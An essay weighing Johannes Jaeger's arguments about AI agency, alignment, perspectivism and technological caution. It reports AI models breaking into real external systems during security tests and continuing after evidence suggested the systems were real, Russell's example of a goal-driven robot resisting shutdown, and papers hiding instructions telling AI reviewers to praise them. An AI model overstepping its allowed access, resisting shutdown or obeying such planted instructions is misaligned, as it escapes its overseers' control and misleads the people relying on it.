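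Jaeger told Sheffield that AI agents are also flooding the world with unreliable software and science. People use code they haven't properly checked, and researchers use AI to write papers that other researchers use AI to read. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Whether such code is reliable depends on how well people and other programs test it.

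Jaeger exaggerated when he said that almost all submissions to computer science conferences now contain made-up references. GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, checked the 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and reported made-up references in about 50 of them, or 1%. The share among submissions may be higher, since reviewers reject most papers.

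He blames much of this on haste. Venture capital investors need profits, so they reward speed, and companies move quickly without asking what a technology is for. The executives who backed a slowdown partly confirm this, since they asked for a coordinated one, which suggests that each company fears losing ground if it slows down alone. Huamani also found tech leaders who bristled at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety by themselves.

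Jaeger's remedy is to treat alignment as fitting tools to human needs. He wrote in 2023 that this takes good design, political action and regulation, which he called urgent. He contrasts this with adjusting ourselves to superior beings, but few alignment researchers aim for that. Most try to make AI systems do what people intend, which also fits tools to human needs. Jaeger's emphasis on politics is still useful, because engineers can't settle alone whose needs a tool should serve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made one proposal of this kind when he called on AI companies to give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to doing so.

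### When models reached real systems

In 2023 Jaeger judged it "extremely unlikely" that an unaligned, autonomous AGI would escape its computing environment. He expected that for the foreseeable future algorithms would rely on people to affect the world. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

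Jaeger's prediction still holds if taken literally. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked together or tried to evade oversight, so they were not free-running agents in his sense. People had also set the task and supplied the connection. But the runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody approved the individual steps. If the models still count as relying on people, that reliance is not much of a safeguard.

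Harm like this doesn't require natural agency. A virus is not an agent by Jaeger's definition, because it can't make its own parts without a host cell, but it can still kill people. The test cases required only a task, the ability to find steps towards it, access to outside systems and weak checks. Because Jaeger thought artificial agents unlikely, he advised people to worry instead about how narrow AI affects human behaviour. His advice leaves out programs that do harm on their own while pursuing a goal that people gave them.

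Such a program could even come to protect itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot ordered to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. Anthropic reported nothing of this kind in the four cases. But while Jaeger derives self-protection from the need to stay alive, Russell's example shows how it could follow from an assigned goal instead.

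Jaeger might say that the models failed because an algorithm can't step outside the frame people give it. The models had to work out what kind of situation they were in, and they often got it wrong. But one model did eventually realise that the systems were real and stopped, although it carried on in most reruns. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of another model the same evidence without the earlier part of the task, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. So that model could often interpret the evidence correctly, but in the middle of a task its reasoning favoured interpretations that let it continue, as people's reasoning does too.

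The cases also show why regulation and good intentions are not enough. A rule that a model must stay within certain limits only works if its developers know how to keep it there, and Anthropic's own tests had not led the company to expect misbehaviour this serious.

### Who should decide

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public over the kind of delegation Jaeger warns against. Mills, a reporter at Axios, wrote that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view use self-driving cars as an example, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Amodei had said in February that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he has also said that they will want to stay in charge of many other decisions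 even if AI would make them better. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected any "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to keep their agency over the future.

Mills also described an Anthropic slide, made public in a lawsuit, that presented the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The religious language clearly fits Jaeger's argument, but one slide from several years ago is weak evidence of what the company believes now.

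Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of talking about human control without changing what they were building. Axios stood by its report.

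Jaeger's distinction between small and large worlds helps show where Amodei's line might be. Traffic is messy, but people largely agree on what good driving is and can count the accidents. If a self-driving car has fewer accidents than human drivers, the fact that it has no life to lose is no reason to keep a person at the wheel. Amodei also imagined AI distributing a society's wealth in one possible future economy, but there is no agreed measure of how to do that well, so somebody first has to decide what matters. Many decisions fall in between. For example, a hospital can count how many patients survive, but whom it should treat first is also a question of fairness.

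People could also lose control by handing over one task after another. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. This is close to Jaeger's fear, and it could come true even if each handover looked sensible.

Jaeger argues that machines should not govern because they have no agency, judgment or responsibility. This argument would lose much of its force if AI systems consistently made better decisions than people, and it would not apply to a real artificial agent, which Jaeger thinks a biology laboratory could one day produce. Amodei compared the question to the old argument over autocracy and said that efficiency does not justify giving up self-determination. His reason does not depend on what AI is, since people can refuse to be ruled even by a wise dictator, who has agency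 and judgment.

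## The science and society he wants instead

Jaeger wants people to keep control of technology and to change both what they use it for and how they do science. He describes the choice as one between "hypermodernism" and "metamodernism". Modern thinkers trusted science and technology to bring progress. Postmodern critics then pointed out how much of what people call knowledge depends on their culture and who holds power. Jaeger told Sheffield that people had been too sure of themselves and needed this criticism, but that somebody now has to build something again. Hypermodernists try to solve the problems that technology has caused with more and faster technology. Metamodernists try to rebuild shared knowledge and institutions while admitting that they may be wrong.

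If AI let researchers write more papers than their colleagues could review, a hypermodernist would build an AI to review them, while a metamodernist would first ask why anyone needs so many papers.

Other writers use the word "metamodernism" differently, so Jaeger's proposals have to be judged on their own merits. In *Metamodernism*, the scholar of religion Jason Ānanda Josephson Storm offers a theory for the humanities and social sciences that treats categories such as religion and art as temporary zones of stability in a changing society. Jonathan Rowson (2021), in *Metamodernism and the Perception of Context*, calls it a feeling. For Jaeger it is both a political philosophy and a principle for doing science. He admits in Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) that it still lacks a story to rival those of living forever and conquering the galaxy.

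### Knowledge for limited beings

Jaeger thinks scientists, like all other organisms, are small beings in a large world who see it from a particular position. He cites the philosophers Ronald Giere, William Wimsatt and Michela Massimi for the claim that no living being has a "god's eye view".

Giere's main example was colour vision. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor in their eyes, but some colour-blind people have only two, so they can't distinguish certain objects that look red and green to others. The object and the eye together determine the colour a person sees, so it depends on the viewer but isn't the viewer's choice. Giere thought that instruments and theories work the same way. Infrared and X-ray telescopes produce different pictures of the same galaxy, and astronomers learn something true from each.

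This differs from "anything goes", the idea that every opinion is as good as any other, which Jaeger calls extremely dangerous. He told Sheffield that the world is a certain way whatever people claim, and that people learn what it is like by trying things. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, perspectivists make concessions to anti-realism but keep a form of realism.

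Wimsatt explained that limited beings can tell what is real by looking for things they can detect in several independent ways. By 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin had compared about a dozen ways of estimating how many molecules a standard amount of a substance contains, using evidence as different as the jiggling of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. The results roughly agreed, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if molecules didn't exist. Wimsatt also warned that methods can agree because they share a mistaken assumption.

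For Massimi, a perspective is the set of practices of one scientific community at a given time, as the philosopher Angela Potochnik explains in a review of her work. Jaeger believes that most theorists in neuroscience assume the brain is a computer. If he is right, they can't expose that assumption by checking one another's results, and they need colleagues who start from a different assumption. This is a good reason to want many approaches running at once, as Jaeger does.

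Perspectivism also poses a problem for Jaeger. Levin, whom he attacks, treats the machine as one of several useful ways to view a body, which is close to Giere's position. A perspectivist would ask which questions each view is best for answering. Jaeger can still reject the claim that organisms are nothing but machines, but his own claim that no algorithm can ever do what organisms do is just as sweeping. To support it, he would need the kind of agreement between independent methods that Perrin had.

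Jaeger accepts that his science would rest on assumptions too. He wants scientists to state theirs openly and to call them solid enough to work with, but not certain. He also recommends his own assumptions because they give us "a much more humane and useful and fun world". When critics object that he is building a philosophy to suit the world he wants, he asks why he would build one he didn't want. Wanting a certain world is a good reason to choose a plan, but not to believe a claim about cells or minds, which don't depend on what we want, so Freud's warning about wishful beliefs applies to Jaeger as well.

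Jaeger's proposals for laboratory science are modest. He would keep computer models as tools but stop treating them as a picture of the world. He said on Brain Inspired that geneticists usually discard mutants that die, and suggested studying these mutants on a large scale to map which constraints an organism can't live without. Biologists already do something similar. In 2006 a team in Japan tried to delete each of the roughly 4,300 genes of *Escherichia coli* and failed with about 300, which are probably essential. Jaeger would have to show that his interpretation leads to a discovery that such a list of genes doesn't. He replies that no single experiment can decide between basic assumptions, but that different assumptions still lead researchers to ask different questions.

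Jaeger recommends *The Blind Spot* (2024), by the physicists Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson, whose view is close to his own. One of the book's examples is temperature. People began with the feeling of hot and cold, built thermometers, and eventually explained temperature by the motion of molecules. Some then concluded that only the molecules were real and that the feeling was a kind of illusion, although nobody could have developed the theory without it. Frank, Gleiser and Thompson want scientists to treat experience as something science depends on.

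A physicist can reply that although we learn about molecules through experience, they existed long before anyone felt warm. Frank, Gleiser and Thompson accept that living beings came out of the physical universe, but argue that we know that universe only through experience. They also connect the blind spot to the climate crisis, but they don't take the living cell as a guide to how society should work. A reader can agree with them about science and still reject the next step in Jaeger's argument.

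### From the organism to society

In June 2020 Jaeger told a seminar at the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study (STIAS) in South Africa that "society is an organism not a machine", according to STIAS's *No Newton of a blade of grass* (2020). By 2026 he had become more careful, and told Brain Inspired that the idea that society is a superorganism is "completely fascist", because an organism is totalitarian towards its parts. A healthy human body, for example, makes billions of its cells kill themselves every day. He now says that societies are less integrated than organisms and should have a looser coherence that leaves room for differences.

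Jaeger keeps a lesson about survival, which he calls one of the main theses of his book. A cell lasts because its parts maintain one another and the boundary around them. He argues that people, likewise, can be free as individuals only if robust social and natural structures support them. Someone without a school, a fair court or clean water has few real choices, even if few laws restrict what they do.

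Jaeger also argues from ecology that people are changing their surroundings so fast that their inborn behaviour may stop working. An organism's inborn behaviour stores the results of a very long process of trial and error, which help only as long as its surroundings stay much the same. He adds that ecosystems stop any organism from growing without limit, since it eventually runs short of something. For the same reason, he says that Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paper clips, would soon run out of materials. But the materials in Bostrom's story include people, so this limit would do little to protect us.

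Jaeger compares accelerating technology with cancer. In 2020 he said that cells multiply by default, so a body stays healthy only if something holds them back. On this view, a tumour forms when that restraint fails. The comparison shows that he objects to growth without a purpose, not to all growth. But a tumour does nothing for the body, whereas technology has done a great deal for people. Doctors also agree on what a healthy body is, while much of politics consists of arguing about what a healthy society is. Jaeger's complaint about the lack of progress in meeting basic needs goes too far as well, since the share of children who die before five has fallen by more than half since 1990, partly because of vaccines.

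Facts about organisms can't settle that argument. David Hume pointed out in 1740 that writers often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Jaeger and colleagues say that self-production gives every organism a minimal standard, by which the right thing to do is whatever keeps it alive. But a dictatorship can keep itself going for generations, and that doesn't make it good. They also draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that moral thinking depends on what people care about. That is a better starting point for politics, but people care about different things, and biology can't determine whose concerns should take priority.

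Organic views of society also have an ugly history. In *Reenchanted Science* (1996), the historian Anne Harrington follows German scientists who opposed the machine view between the 1890s and the Nazi period. They included the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who introduced the idea of the *Umwelt*, the world as a particular animal perceives it, which Jaeger also uses. In 1920 Uexküll published a "biology of the state" that described the state as an organism, favoured monarchy and warned of parasites. Harrington also follows the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who studied how brain-injured soldiers adapted as whole persons. Goldstein, a Jewish socialist, had to leave Germany after the Nazis arrested him in 1933.

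So thinking in wholes does not make anyone a fascist, and Jaeger has explicitly rejected the superorganism. But if people with such similar views of biology could hold such different politics, those views don't support Jaeger's politics either. His point about freedom doesn't depend on them, though. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that freedom means being able to lead a life one has reason to value, which requires health care, education and much else that nobody can provide alone.

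### His proposals, and one example

Jaeger wants people to say what a new technology is for before they build it, then move in small steps and check the consequences of each. He doesn't want to stop technology. He defends the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, as a social movement with a serious aim, but says people now need better methods than breaking things. He also wants science to stop rewarding researchers for publishing a lot. He complained to Sheffield that Levin published about 30 papers a year even before AI, and said nobody could do that much work carefully. The count alone doesn't show this, since the head of a large laboratory is listed as an author on papers that many people worked on.

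For AI, Jaeger proposes "intelligence augmentation", meaning tools that help people think. The idea goes back at least to the engineer Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report on augmenting human intellect. Jaeger's favourite example is the computer in *Star Trek*. The crew call it "Computer", ask it for information and make the decisions themselves. He thinks designers should make people address real systems in the same way, to remind them that they are not talking to a person.

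For example, journal editors considering an AI tool to help review scientific papers would begin with its purpose. If they want to get through more papers, they could let the tool write the reviews, but researchers might respond by submitting even more. If they want to catch more mistakes, they could have it check whether the references exist and the numbers add up. In 2016, Michèle Nuijten and colleagues checked the numbers in psychology papers with statcheck, a simple program that recalculates statistical results. In about one paper in eight, they found an error that might have changed a conclusion.

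The tool would report its findings to a human reviewer, who would still judge whether the paper's question was worth asking. Jaeger warns of a "responsibility sink", a person whose only job is to take the blame when a machine is wrong. A reviewer who approves fifty AI reports in an evening is close to being one, so the editors would have to give reviewers enough time to read.

The next step would be a small trial. The machine-learning conference ICLR ran one in 2025, when Nitya Thakkar, James Zou and colleagues used a language model to comment on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. The model pointed out problems such as vague remarks, and the reviewers decided what to do about them. About 27% of those who received comments revised their reviews, and judges who compared the versions usually preferred the new ones. Editors with that purpose would need to measure whether reviewers caught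 more mistakes, which this trial didn't show. They would also have to look for side effects. In the same year, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them.

The last step is to change what researchers gain from publishing. In 2010 the German Research Foundation told grant applicants to list no more than five of their papers, so a sixth would not help them. A rule like this does more to reduce the flood of papers than any reviewing tool could.

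The plan is sensible, and someone who believes the mind is a computer could adopt all of it. Jaeger's philosophy matters only if the tool becomes better than reviewers at judging papers. Even then, he would keep the human reviewers, because he thinks real judgment needs a living being. The editors could instead test whether the tool or the reviewers make better decisions, but they would first have to agree on what a good decision is.

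### How much caution

Jaeger's case for small steps rests on his claim that whenever you interfere in a complex system, "something goes wrong". If he means only that every intervention has some unwanted effect, he may be right, but that is not a reason to hold back. The smallpox vaccine killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and vaccination ended it. If he means that interventions generally do more harm than good, smallpox vaccination is a clear counterexample.

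Testing also takes time, and people can die in the meantime. In 2015 European regulators gave a favourable opinion on RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine. The World Health Organization wanted pilot programmes first, partly because meningitis had been more common among vaccinated children in a large trial. The pilots in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi showed no such danger, and deaths among eligible young children fell by 13%. The organization recommended the vaccine for wide use in 2021. Malaria killed hundreds of thousands of African children in each of those six years. The caution was reasonable given what people knew in 2015, but it delayed wide use of a vaccine that could have prevented some of these deaths.

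Small steps can also miss the danger altogether. Around 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in refrigerators. A trial in a thousand kitchens would have shown no danger. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out only in 1974 that CFCs from all over the world could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Jaeger's method therefore also requires people to keep watching a technology after it has spread and to be able to withdraw it.

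Jaeger doesn't know how to get societies to do any of this. He told Sheffield that humanity urgently needs to stop and think but has never been less able to, which leaves him "a little clueless". He mentions the idea that the 1,500 richest people could solve most of the world's problems if they changed their minds, but says the hard part would still be making solutions work with real people.

The CFC case gives him some reason for hope. In 1987, thirteen years after the warning, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production, and they later phased CFCs out almost completely. But they had advantages they lack with AI. A few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were being developed, and no country expected to dominate the others by making more CFCs.
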